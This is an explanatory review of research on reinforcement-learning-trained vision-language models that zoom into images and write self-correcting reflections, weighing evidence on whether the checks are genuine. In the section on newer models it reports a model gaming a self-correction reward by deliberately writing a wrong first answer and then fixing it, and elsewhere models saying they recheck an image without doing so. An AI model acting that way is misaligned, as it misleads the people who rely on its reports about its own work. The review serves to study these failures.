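# Visual search and self-correction in multimodal models trained by reinforcement learning: what is observed and whether it is real

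## How multimodal models are trained to look at an image more than once

A multimodal model, often called a vision-language model in the literature, is a language model that also takes images as input. Until 2025, most such models encoded a picture once and wrote their answer from that encoding. Newer ones can pause while reasoning, request an enlarged view of part of the picture, and continue with the enlargement added to what they already have. Developers teach this largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the successful attempts. The resulting models zoom in on parts of a photograph, compare one region with another, and write that they are checking or correcting themselves. Researchers disagree about how much of this apparently careful inspection is real.

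### Image tokens, and why small objects disappear

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces of words that it converts into lists of numbers. A separate network called the vision encoder divides an image into small square patches and converts those into lists of numbers too. The language model can attend to these image tokens as it attends to words. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, each block of 28 by 28 pixels becomes one token, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens.

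Processing more tokens takes more money and computing time, so developers cap the number per image. Recent Claude models take at most 4,784 image tokens and 2,576 pixels along the longer side, and the system shrinks larger images before the model receives them. A street sign 40 pixels across in a 7,680 by 4,320 pixel image shrinks to about 13 pixels. That is less than half the width of one patch, so the sign shares its token with whatever surrounds it.

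The problem was worse a few years ago. Wu and Xie (2023), in *V*, a paper on guided visual search, pointed out that encoders were usually trained on images of 224 by 224 or 336 by 336 pixels, that systems often shrank incoming pictures to match, and that the models of the time could not identify missing details or request them. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Divide, Conquer and Combine*, measured the loss of accuracy. They cropped very large photographs to various sizes around the relevant objects and asked four models the same questions about each version. All four were less accurate when the picture included more of the surrounding scene. Giving the models only the key region raised accuracy again, and giving them a written description of the objects and their positions raised it about as much, an early hint that text can sometimes substitute for pixels.

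Larger patch budgets help, but they still have limits. OpenAI's guide to image inputs describes a setting for its GPT-6 Astra model that keeps most images at their original size, up to 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A 7,680 by 4,320 pixel image would need 32,400 patches, so the system would reject it.

The other remedy is to enlarge only the part that matters. *Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025) does this with a program that keeps the full-resolution original. When the model specifies a rectangle, the program crops it from the original, enlarges it as far as the token cap allows and returns it. This restores pixels lost in shrinking and spreads each object over more patches. The extra patches seem to help even when no pixels were lost. In the paper's demonstration, the model was asked which of two nearly touching lines is higher at month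 48 on a line chart of 1,325 by 777 pixels, which is small enough not to be shrunk. It answered wrongly in 36 of 40 attempts without the tool and correctly in all 40 with it.

### One rollout with two calls

A request to crop and enlarge a region is a call, the enlarged region that comes back is a crop, and one complete attempt at a question, from first word to final answer, is a rollout. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, print an example in which the model has to identify the colour of a motorcyclist's helmet in a crowded photograph. Their example has one call. With a second one added for illustration, it would go like this:

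1. The model receives the question and the image tokens of the whole photograph.
2. It writes some reasoning, its chain of thought: the rider is at the lower left, and the helmet is too small to judge.
3. It writes a call, which contains four numbers marking the corners of a rectangle in that part of the picture.
4. A program outside the model makes the crop, encodes it as new image tokens and appends them to everything so far.
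5. The model writes that the crop contains two riders and makes another call, with a tighter rectangle around one head.
6. The new crop arrives. The model writes that the helmet is white and gives "white" as its answer.

The model doesn't have to call the cropping tool. After each stretch of reasoning, it can answer or crop again, until it reaches a limit that the developers set. *Deep But Reliable* (2025), a paper on training longer searches, allows five turns.

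By step 6, the model's context contains the original view, its own text, two sets of coordinates and two crops. Any of these could have led it to write "white". Reading the rollout cannot establish that the last crop was the cause, although the text gives that impression.

### What the training pays for

Most of these systems rely on an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. A correct answer scores, say, 1 and a wrong one 0. No one scores the individual calls, because no one has a key that lists the right places to look. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an early open system of this kind, adds a reward for correct formatting. It also adds a tool bonus, an extra reward for making a call, but only when the answer is right. Some other developers begin with a cold start, which is supervised training on example rollouts before any reinforcement learning.

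To turn rewards into changes in the model, nearly everyone in this field uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The training program samples a group of rollouts on the same question, scores each one and compares it with the rest of its group. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, write out the central quantity, called the advantage:

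advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Zheng and colleagues sample 16 rollouts per question. If 4 of the 16 are correct and only the outcome reward counts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct rollouts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. To keep this adjustment small, the algorithm limits how much credit it gives for moving any token's probability away from its old value, and many versions also penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy.

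If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, none scores above the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed questions that their starting model always or never got right. Among questions about fine visual detail, they kept only those that became solvable with the correct region of the image, so the training set favours zooming even before the model receives any reward.

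Every token the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a useful call, a pointless call, a remark about double-checking, or the answer. The crops are exempt because the model did not write them. A habit that turns up equally often in right and wrong rollouts should, on average, get no net reinforcement, but one that merely accompanies right answers is reinforced exactly as if it had caused them. A tool bonus also rewards the call itself, whatever the crop contributed. These effects follow from the arithmetic alone, and they are the main reason to be suspicious of impressive-looking behaviour in these models.

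### Two origins

Interest in self-correction began with text models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, along with an account of R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning with simple rule-based rewards and no examples of reasoning. During training, the model's responses grew longer and began to include reflective statements, in which it says that it is checking, doubting or correcting its work. DeepSeek described an "aha moment", named after a passage that Zhou and colleagues quote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Several groups, including Zhou and colleagues, then tried to get the same effect with images. The presence of reflective statements does not establish that the model is correcting mistakes.

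OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (April 16, 2025) presented o3 and o4-mini as the company's first models to crop, zoom and rotate pictures within their chain of thought, without help from a separate specialised model. In one published example, a user asks what is written in a photographed notebook. According to OpenAI's summary of the reasoning, o3 loads the photograph, finds the writing upside down, rotates the picture and then crops its lower part. The announcement also acknowledged that the models sometimes made redundant tool calls, misread what they had correctly zoomed into, and took different routes on different attempts, some of which ended in wrong answers.

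In 2023, Wu and Xie built a system that searched images using a procedure they had designed. It listed the objects it still needed, split the image into quarters, ranked the quarters by where the object was likely to be, and repeated this until it found the object or the pieces became too small. With o3, the model itself decided when and where to zoom, and OpenAI did not disclose how it had achieved this. Academic and company groups tried to reproduce o3's behaviour in the open by using the kind of training used for R1. *LogT* (2026) presents a later visual search system and compares it with several of the results, including DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Chain-of-Focus and Mini-o3. All of its open baselines start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B and have zooming as their only image tool. This makes them easy to compare, but it also means that much of the published evidence concerns one fairly small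 model.

OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT and deprecated it for developers. According to OpenAI's developer page *Code Interpreter*, GPT-6 Astra can now crop, zoom, rotate and read individual pixels by writing Python code. At Google, Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, reports that the company trained that model to zoom without a prompt when it detects fine detail, and that code execution improves quality by 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks. Google's *Code execution* illustrates the feature with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, listed in September among the company's latest models. In Anthropic's developer material, users attach a zoom tool to Claude. Yasser and Abrams report that, on 100 questions about dense charts in July 2026, the tool raised Claude Fable 5's score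 from 29% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13% to 44%. It also raised the average cost of a Fable 5 answer from 8 cents to 95, because each call adds reasoning as well as pixels. The comparison shows that the tool, with the reasoning and pixels it adds, improves answers about charts, but it does not separate their effects.

### The benchmarks

Three sets of questions recur in almost every paper on the subject. All use large pictures and ask about small things in them.

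| Benchmark | Questions | Image size in pixels | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 191 | 2,246 × 1,582 on average | 115 on an attribute of an object, such as colour or material; 76 on the relative position of two objects |
| HR-Bench 8K | 200 | about 8K | 100 on a single object's attributes; 100 on relations between objects |
| HR-Bench 4K | the same 200 | about 4K | the same, on smaller cut-outs around the relevant objects |
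| VisualProbe, hard subset | 106 | 4,944 × 3,980 on average | small details in complex real-world scenes |

V*, by Wu and Xie, consists of multiple-choice questions with two or four options. Random guessing scores 36% overall and 50% on the position questions, while people score 98.95%. HR-Bench, by Wang and colleagues, presents each question several times with the options in rotated order and averages the results, so a model doesn't benefit from favoring option A. People scored 87% on it. The 4K images are cropped from the 8K ones, so the gap between a model's scores on the two sets shows roughly how much the extra surroundings lower its score.

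VisualProbe has easy, medium and hard subsets, and papers tend to focus on the hard one. *InSight-o3* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, describes the hard questions as often impossible to solve in a single glance. *Deep But Reliable* says that even people struggle to find the targets. VisualProbe is probably the most likely of the three benchmarks to require looking at an image more than once.

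V* no longer leaves much room for improvement. OpenAI reported 95.7% for o3 in April 2025 and called the benchmark largely solved, and Zheng and colleagues reached 90.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The test sets are also small. One question on V* is worth half a percentage point, and at 90% accuracy the sampling error alone is about four points either way. On the hard part of VisualProbe, at 50% accuracy, it is nearly ten points. Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, but a difference of one or two points on V* is at most four questions.

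Baseline scores also vary. Zheng and colleagues measured 71.2% on V* for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Shao and colleagues got 80.6% from the same model when it answered directly and 62.8% when it was given tools it had not learned to use. A score of 90.1% is therefore a gain of 18.9, 9.5 or 27.3 points, depending on the baseline, so a reported improvement means little without knowing how the baseline was tested.

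### "Emergent" and "genuine"

Papers on these models often call a behaviour emergent, which can mean at least three things. It may mean that developers did not train the model on example rollouts containing the behaviour, as when they skip the cold start. It may mean that they rewarded only right answers, never the behaviour directly. Or it may mean that the model did not have the behaviour at all before reinforcement learning.

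A behaviour can be called emergent because it was not demonstrated, not rewarded, or not present before training, and it may meet only some of these criteria. DeepEyes had no cold start, so no one demonstrated zooming to it. But its tool bonus rewarded tool calls, and Zheng and colleagues say that the ability builds on the starting model's existing skill at locating objects. Its zooming is therefore emergent in the first sense but hardly in the other two. Its more specific habits, such as comparing two regions, have a stronger claim to be emergent because no term in the reward is specific to them. It is hardest to show that a behaviour is new, because this requires searching for it in the model before training, and a rare habit is easy to miss.

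None of the three shows whether a behaviour affects the answer. As a working test, a look is genuine if the model would have answered differently had it seen something different. In the helmet example, one would replace the final crop with one showing a red helmet and let the model finish. The answer depended on the crop if the model now says "red", but if it still says "white", the second look made no difference on this question, however well the model had placed the rectangle. Similarly, a reflective statement such as "Let me check the image again" describes a real check only if a different image could have led to a different conclusion.

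How the result can be interpreted depends on what replaces the crop. If the experimenter substitutes random noise and the answer stays "white", the model may have ignored the crop. It may also have recognised the noise as useless and relied on the original view, where the helmet was just about legible. In that case, it would have used a real crop if it had needed one. A crop with contradictory content distinguishes these cases better, though the model never encountered such crops in training. Shao and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that writing the call itself helps, because it commits the model to a place and a target before any crop arrives. A model could then gain accuracy from zooming and still fail the test on every crop it receives.

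## Does the "aha moment" in image reasoning correct mistakes?

We first ask whether reflective statements change answers, and whether they improve them, before asking whether they depend on the image. The earliest evidence with images dates from March 2025, when Zhou and colleagues announced the first successful reproduction of R1-Zero's "aha moment" in a multimodal model.

### VisualThinker-R1-Zero

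Zhou and colleagues trained their 2-billion-parameter model, VisualThinker-R1-Zero, from the base version of Qwen2-VL-2B. That version had not gone through instruction tuning, the supervised training that teaches a model to answer requests rather than just continue text. The training questions came from SAT, a set of 218,000 question-answer pairs about scenes from a physics engine. They used the part on static scenes, which has questions about where objects are, which one is nearer and how many there are. A response earned one point for a correct answer and one for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags, but nothing for reflection.

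After 1,500 training steps, accuracy had risen from 31.38% to 59.47% on CV-Bench, a set of 2,638 questions about position, counting, depth and distance. Supervised training on the same data reached 57.84%. The "aha moment" is a passage in which the model concludes that a bed is not above a doorway and then writes, "But wait! I can think of something else." The printed excerpt ends there, so it doesn't show whether the model changed its answer or whether it should have. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often such passages occurred.

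Much of the 28-point gain probably did not come from reflection. The base model tended to produce HTML code instead of an answer. It scored 0.16% on the depth questions and 0.0% on VSR, another benchmark of spatial relations. Scores so far below guessing mean that the model was failing to give answers the scoring program could read, a problem that reinforcement learning fixes quickly.

The same training also raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned version of the model, from 55.64% to 66.03%. This version was the more accurate of the two, though it did not show the "aha moment". Its reasoning was empty. For example, when asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, it wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, and then answered "box". Accuracy rose even when Zhou and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the vision encoder. They also tried rewarding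 longer reasoning, at 0.001 points per token. Responses grew longer but accuracy stayed roughly flat, and one response kept listing where a giraffe was and was not until it reached the length limit.

Zhou and colleagues regard the instruction-tuned result as superficial and the base model as the route to a true "aha moment". Their numbers fit at least as well with the explanation that written reasoning contributes little on these questions and "But wait!" serves no purpose. A single excerpt can't show which explanation is right.

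### Counting reflective words

Researchers usually then count these moments. *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule used to sort its training data. A program converts each response to lower case and labels it an "aha moment" if it contains any of eight strings: "wait", "again", "double-check", "hmm", "mistake", "alternatively", "check" and "i should confirm". Because the program matches strings and not whole words, it can mislabel ordinary descriptions of pictures. "A waiter in a checkered shirt leans against the wall" would match three times, on "wait", "check" and "again". To follow their own models during training, Chen and colleagues plotted a narrower set of four expressions.

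Even a perfect count of keywords such as "wait" would not measure correction, because a model can write them without changing its answer. Suppose a model is asked how many mugs are on a shelf, and the correct answer is three. Before training, it writes, "I count three mugs. The answer is 3." After training, it writes, "I count three mugs. Wait, let me double-check. Left, middle, right. Hmm, the last one has a handle, so it is a mug. The answer is 3." Over 100 questions like this one, the share of responses with a keyword rises from 0% to 100%, but no answer changes. GRPO can cause this change by itself if the wordier style happens to be slightly more common among correct answers.

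Chen and colleagues call the reflective statements in their models authentic because they trained those models with GRPO alone, never on examples of reflection. They also acknowledge that more of these statements did not necessarily mean higher scores. In a separate experiment, they used supervised learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 55,000 examples that contained reflective keywords, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 31.8 to 21.3. Training on 25,000 examples without the keywords lowered the average to 21.6, so imitating another model's reasoning, rather than the keywords, seems to have caused the drop.

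*First Try Matters* (2025), a study of text-only mathematics, uses a better measure. It extracts every candidate answer from the chain of thought, in order, and checks each against the answer key. A step from one candidate to the next counts as a correction only if the first is wrong and the second is right. By this measure, the 100 mug questions contain no corrections. The eight models in *First Try Matters* reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what one would expect if reflection were mainly for catching errors.

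### The words were there before the training

Models may use reflective wording even before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, on 500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. They counted a response as reflective only if it contained a listed keyword and a second language model also classified it as reflective. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives. Even "check again" can produce one, for example when a response describes trying successive values of a number. The base model still gave reflective responses to a fair number of questions, and its outputs included "Aha! I can use this" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero gave such responses more often, so reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a behavior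 that the base model already showed.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether reflective responses are more accurate. They took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the reflective responses with the others on the same question. This is fairer than pooling all questions, because hard questions may prompt both more reflection and more errors. The reflective responses were more accurate on just over half of the questions. Reflection is therefore an unreliable sign of accuracy, though it may sometimes help.

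Another text-only study, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), examined how models check their work after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers this way, and all five were formatting fixes. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points to the opposite case, a replication of R1's training in which the model corrected itself without any "wait, wait" phrasing, so a keyword count would have missed the correction.

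The other sign that Zhou and colleagues took from R1-Zero was growing response length, and Liu and colleagues have a mundane explanation for that as well. Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, so responses can lengthen without better reasoning. The formula Zhou and colleagues print includes this division.

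None of this shows where VisualThinker's "But wait!" came from. Liu and colleagues tested only text models, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how many reflective statements Qwen2-VL-2B made before training. The next case suggests that multimodal models may also make fewer such statements before training than text models do.

### A reflective phrase added by design

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-Rethinker*, found that reinforcement learning on images did not reliably produce self-correction. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, did not reflect of its own accord, and its reasoning did not lengthen with training as it tends to in text-only mathematics. So they put the reflection in themselves, with a method they call forced rethinking:

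1. The model writes a complete response to a question.
2. For a fraction of responses, the training program appends one of three phrases: "Wait, does it seem right?", "Wait, there might be a mistake" or "Wait, let's double check".
3. The model continues from there to a new final answer.
4. The program keeps at most two rethinking rollouts per question, and only ones whose final answer is correct.
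5. An additional supervised loss trains the model to imitate the rollouts it kept.

The prompt at this stage also tells the model to question itself regularly and suggests wording such as "Wait a moment". The developers supplied these words and trained the model to repeat them, so the resulting reflective statements are not emergent in any useful sense. Step 4 requires the final answer to be right but doesn't require the first answer to be wrong, so a rollout passes the filter if the model gets the right answer, writes "Wait, let's double check" and repeats the answer. The model can therefore learn to confirm its first answer as easily as to correct it.

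Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than one trained without forced rethinking. The gain was largest on two sets of mathematics problems with pictures, MathVision (from 29.8% to 32.3%) and MathVista (from 72.4% to 74.9%). On three other benchmarks it was between 0.2 and 1.0 points. These gains may not come from corrected mistakes, because the supervised loss also gives the model extra practice on correct solutions. When Wang and colleagues made the model without this training rethink every answer, it improved on average but sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

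VL-Rethinker reflects more on some benchmarks than on others. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model judges when rethinking is worthwhile, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because the model could also have learned to associate reflective phrases with certain types of question. Its reflection also didn't transfer well to new tasks. In *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026) asked models to point to row and column headers in pictures of tables. VL-Rethinker-7B pointed correctly 15.1% of the time, compared with 17.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from, and its reflections generally failed to correct its mistakes.

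### Why correction requires telling right answers from wrong ones

Rethinking can spoil answers as well as fix them, and a little arithmetic shows what decides the balance. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that reflection corrects, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *d*

At *p* = 60%, there are 1.5 right answers for every wrong one, so reflection helps only if *r* is more than 1.5 times *d*. This minimum ratio rises as *p* increases.

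Suppose the model cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. It discards a share *s* of them at random and tries again, and each new attempt has the same probability *p* of being right as the first. Then *r* = *s* × *p* and *d* = *s* × (1 − *p*), and the two terms cancel, so saying "wait" more often does not improve accuracy. If the model instead discards a share *s*<sub>w</sub> of its wrong answers and a share *s*<sub>r</sub> of its right ones, accuracy changes by *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*s*<sub>w</sub> − *s*<sub>r</sub>). With *p* = 60%, discarding half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones adds 9.6 percentage points. The whole gain comes from the difference between the two shares, which reflects how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones.

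Indiscriminate retrying still helps if new information makes the model's second attempt better than its first. Cropping the image can give the model such information, unlike rereading its own text.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Language models trained with GRPO changed direction midway through their reasoning in about 6.31% of responses, generally without becoming more accurate. Accuracy rose when the experimenters triggered reconsideration only where the model was uncertain. Uncertain answers are presumably wrong more often, so this raises *s*<sub>w</sub> relative to *s*<sub>r</sub>.

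### Voting against self-verification

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, measured this ability directly in multimodal models trained by reinforcement learning. For each question, they sampled four or eight responses from a model and chose a final answer in two ways. Majority voting takes the most common answer, which requires no judgement from the model. In best-of-N with self-verification, the same model is given the question and all the responses, and selects the best one. If the model is good at recognising right answers, self-verification should be more accurate than majority voting, because it can select a right answer that appears in only one response.

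They tested five trained models: two sizes of R1-VL, two of Chen and colleagues' VLAA-Thinker, and VL-Rethinker-7B. One test set was 754 geometry problems from GeoQA, each with a diagram. They also ran the verifier with and without the image. The percentages of correct answers on GeoQA were as follows:

| Model | Single answer | Vote, 4 samples | Self-verified, 4, with image | Self-verified, 4, no image | Vote, 8 samples | Self-verified, 8, with image | Self-verified, 8, no image |
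|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 30.2 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 35.1 | 31.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.2 | 44.5 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 46.4 | 27.5 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 23.5 | 28.0 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 52.1 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 57.7 | 52.3 | 52.9 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 62.1 | 58.9 | 58.9 |

Voting beat self-verification that used the image in nine of the ten comparisons here. It also won all ten on MathVista, by margins of 0.4 points for VL-Rethinker to 17.2 for VLAA-Thinker-3B. VL-Rethinker's is the most informative result, because its developers had trained it specifically to check its own answers. It scored 59.9% when it picked among four of its own answers, no better than when it answered once.

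Wu and colleagues note that the VLAA-Thinker models tended to solve the problem again when told to choose a response, so their very low scores may reflect a failure to follow the instruction rather than poor judgement. Individual gaps of two points are also within sampling error for 754 questions. The experiment used only one verification prompt. *When to Rethink* (2026) found that changing only the wording of the verification prompt clearly changes how well a model verifies its own answers, and that the best wording differs between benchmarks, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Longer checking is not an obvious remedy, because the same study found that adding more self-generated checking steps can amplify errors.

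In Wu and colleagues' tests, removing the image made no consistent difference to how well the models verified responses. Across both test sets and both sample sizes, removing it helped in ten comparisons, hurt in nine and made no difference in one, and the average difference was about a tenth of a point. These results don't really support the paper's most striking claim, that the models verified better without the image. The lack of a consistent benefit from the image is still a problem for a check that is supposed to be visual, although it may be partly because the candidate responses already describe the diagram.

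They also asked GPT-4o-mini to identify responses that contained backtracking or verification, and concluded that these "aha moments" brought no measurable gain, though the evidence is also mixed here. VL-Rethinker's reflective answers were right 65.5% of the time under majority voting, while R1-VL-2B's were right 28.1% of the time under a different decoding method. If these figures come from GeoQA, as their size suggests, reflective answers were a few points more accurate than usual for three of the models, about the same for one and less accurate for one. As with R1-Zero, such differences can't show that reflection caused the accuracy. In 19.5% of the questions VL-Rethinker got wrong, one of the samples it had not selected was both reflective and correct.

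### Newer models

The strongest confirmation from 2026 is *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which appended "Wait" to the finished answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a much better model than any in the table above. The model almost always kept its original answer. Accuracy went from 79.8% to 79.9%, with 0.3% of all answers changing from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong. Appending "Alternatively" corrected no answers and changed 0.3% from right to wrong. *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) reports a similar result when experimenters plant an error in the reasoning itself: every model tested explicitly reflected on the conflict in fewer than 10% of cases.

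Ding and colleagues also tried to train self-correction. With a plain outcome reward, accuracy before and after the correction step stayed nearly identical throughout training, since the reward was the same for being right the first time as for correcting a mistake. They then gave a reward of 1.0 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.75 for being right both times. After about 200 steps, the model was exploiting this reward by reasoning correctly, writing down a wrong first answer, and then fixing it. They finally succeeded by leaving the first answer out of the training update and splicing together halves of different rollouts, so that the model saw many examples of a wrong attempt followed by a right one. Second answers then became more accurate than first answers, and the gap grew as training continued.

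Current commercial models do better than this without special treatment, at least on puzzles. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. They compared the first candidate answer in each visible chain of thought with the final answer. For all eleven models, the final answers were more accurate than the first, by between 0.6 and 11.4 points. The share of wrong first answers that the models corrected ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 22.8% for Qwen 3.8 Max. Qwen got 50.0% right at first and changed 5.9% of its right answers to wrong ones, so the formula above gives a gain of 11.4 − 3.0 = 8.4 points, matching the reported figure.

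This is the best evidence here that some reflection corrects real errors, but it probably overstates how well the models correct themselves, because solving a rebus involves trying out guesses and the method treats an early guess as a first answer. It also covers only the puzzles where both answers are visible. Doubao 2.1 Pro scores 86.4% on that subset and 41.2% on the full set. The more damaging finding is that between 7.7% and 60.2% of the improvements found during reflection, depending on the model, did not survive into the later reasoning. When a model explicitly noticed that its answer conflicted with the evidence, no effective revision followed in a third to two thirds of cases.

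Much larger gains appear when the model receives new visual evidence between attempts. *Reflect-R1* (2026), a study of long videos, reports that without such evidence, reflection typically either repeats the original mistake or changes a correct answer to a wrong one. *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (2026) describes a system that marks the relevant part of the image before the model answers again. It reports a correction rate of 69.0%, though only within a selected subset of cases.

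Tang and colleagues provide the cleaner comparison. In one of their tasks, a model proposes a route through a maze, a program draws the route on the map in red, and the model either revises it or stops. After supervised training on examples of correction, revising added 11.0 points to the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on mazes larger than those in training. After outcome-only GRPO was then applied, the model proposed one route and stopped, so it gained nothing from the option to revise. Tang and colleagues' own method starts some rollouts from saved failures, leaves a random number of early turns out of the training update, and gives partial credit for getting closer to the right route. With this method, revising added 23.0 points. The drawn route helps by making errors visible, which a photograph and a question about it don't ordinarily do.

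## Does "let me check the image again" make a model look again?

A model that writes "wait" might then recheck its arithmetic without using the image. "Let me check the image again" refers specifically to the image, so the working test for a genuine look applies directly. That test is to change the image at that moment and see whether the answer changes. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports this test, which it calls VisualSwap, on 15 open models.

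### Swapping the image

The test has four steps:

1. The model receives image A and a question, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The experimenters replace image A with image B, which looks very similar but has a different right answer to the same question.
3. They append a reflective phrase to the model's text, beginning "Wait, let me check the figure again".
4. The model continues from there to a final answer.

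In one geometry question, a line crosses two parallel lines at an angle that image A labels 60°. The model subtracts this from 180°, halves the result and correctly answers 60°. Image B labels the angle 50°, so the answer should now be (180 − 50) ÷ 2 = 65°. After the reflective phrase, the model kept using 60° in one published case, but in another it read the new label and redid the calculation.

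The 800 image pairs form a benchmark called VS-Bench, with 200 pairs from each of four existing benchmarks: MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and MMMU-Pro. The images include geometry diagrams, charts, function plots and rendered scenes. Image B is the original picture from the source benchmark. Annotators made image A by editing image B with Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, changing only details that affect the answer. Both images have the same resolution, so they produce the same number of image tokens.

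Base accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right when it starts from scratch and sees only image B. Probe accuracy is the share it gets right for image B after the swap. The drop is base accuracy minus probe accuracy, in percentage points. A model that reliably checked the image would have a drop near zero, because image B contains everything it needs. Image B also isn't unusually hard, since models' accuracy on the two images differed by at most 6.3 points when they saw each one alone.

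Six of the models come in two variants. The Instruct variant follows ordinary instructions, while the Thinking variant writes a long chain of thought first. Shi and colleagues' averages over the four sources, in percent, are as follows (some drops differ by 0.1 from the subtraction because of rounding):

| Model | Instruct: base | Instruct: probe | Instruct: drop | Thinking: base | Thinking: probe | Thinking: drop |
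|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 | 46.6 | 22.5 | 76.0 | 36.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5 | 49.6 | 20.9 | 81.1 | 26.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 | 61.8 | 17.9 | 84.9 | 36.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 81.1 | 61.3 | 19.9 | 88.8 | 34.1 | 54.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 63.3 | 29.0 | 34.3 | 79.9 | 19.6 | 60.3 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 69.8 | 27.4 | 42.4 |

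Every model lost a lot of accuracy, and every Thinking variant lost more than its Instruct counterpart. Shi and colleagues describe Thinking models as nearly three times as vulnerable. That fits Qwen3-VL-32B, where the Thinking variant lost 48.3 points and the Instruct variant lost 17.9. Over all six pairs, however, Thinking variants lost an average of 49.9 points and Instruct variants 23.8, a ratio of about two.

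The drop is also an imperfect measure, because a model with higher base accuracy can drop further. Kimi-VL's Thinking variant dropped more than its counterpart even though it was more accurate after the swap. The drops of the Qwen3-VL Thinking models grow from 39.4 points at 8 billion parameters to 54.6 at 235 billion because the larger models solved more questions from scratch. Their probe accuracy stayed low and barely changed with size. Among the Instruct variants, probe accuracy rose from 46.6% at 8 billion parameters to about 61% at 32 and 235 billion.

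Questions that a model had answered correctly for image A are more informative. Repeating that answer after the swap is wrong, so a correct final answer almost certainly depends on image B. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 228 of 675 such questions correctly after the swap (34%), compared with 67% for its Instruct variant. The 8-billion-parameter Thinking and Instruct models scored 38% and 55%. These models therefore do sometimes look again, but the reflective phrase does not reliably indicate when.

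### What this says about reinforcement learning

Comparing the Thinking and Instruct variants can't show that reinforcement learning teaches models to ignore the image, because reinforcement learning isn't the only difference between them. For example, a Thinking model writes much more text about image A before the swap.

Three models can be compared more closely because they are all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The ordinary instruct model drops 19.3 points. OpenVLThinker-7B, which had a supervised cold start followed by GRPO, drops 21.8. VL-Rethinker-7B, whose developers trained it to continue after phrases like "Wait, let's double check", drops 29.3. At first sight, more training in reflection seems to have made the models worse at checking.

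However, their probe accuracies are almost the same, at 29.4%, 28.6% and 27.5%. With 800 questions, each has a sampling error of about ±3 points. The drops differ mainly because the base accuracies differ (48.6%, 50.4% and 56.8%). VL-Rethinker's training added 8.2 points when the model answered from scratch, but none of this gain remained after the swap.

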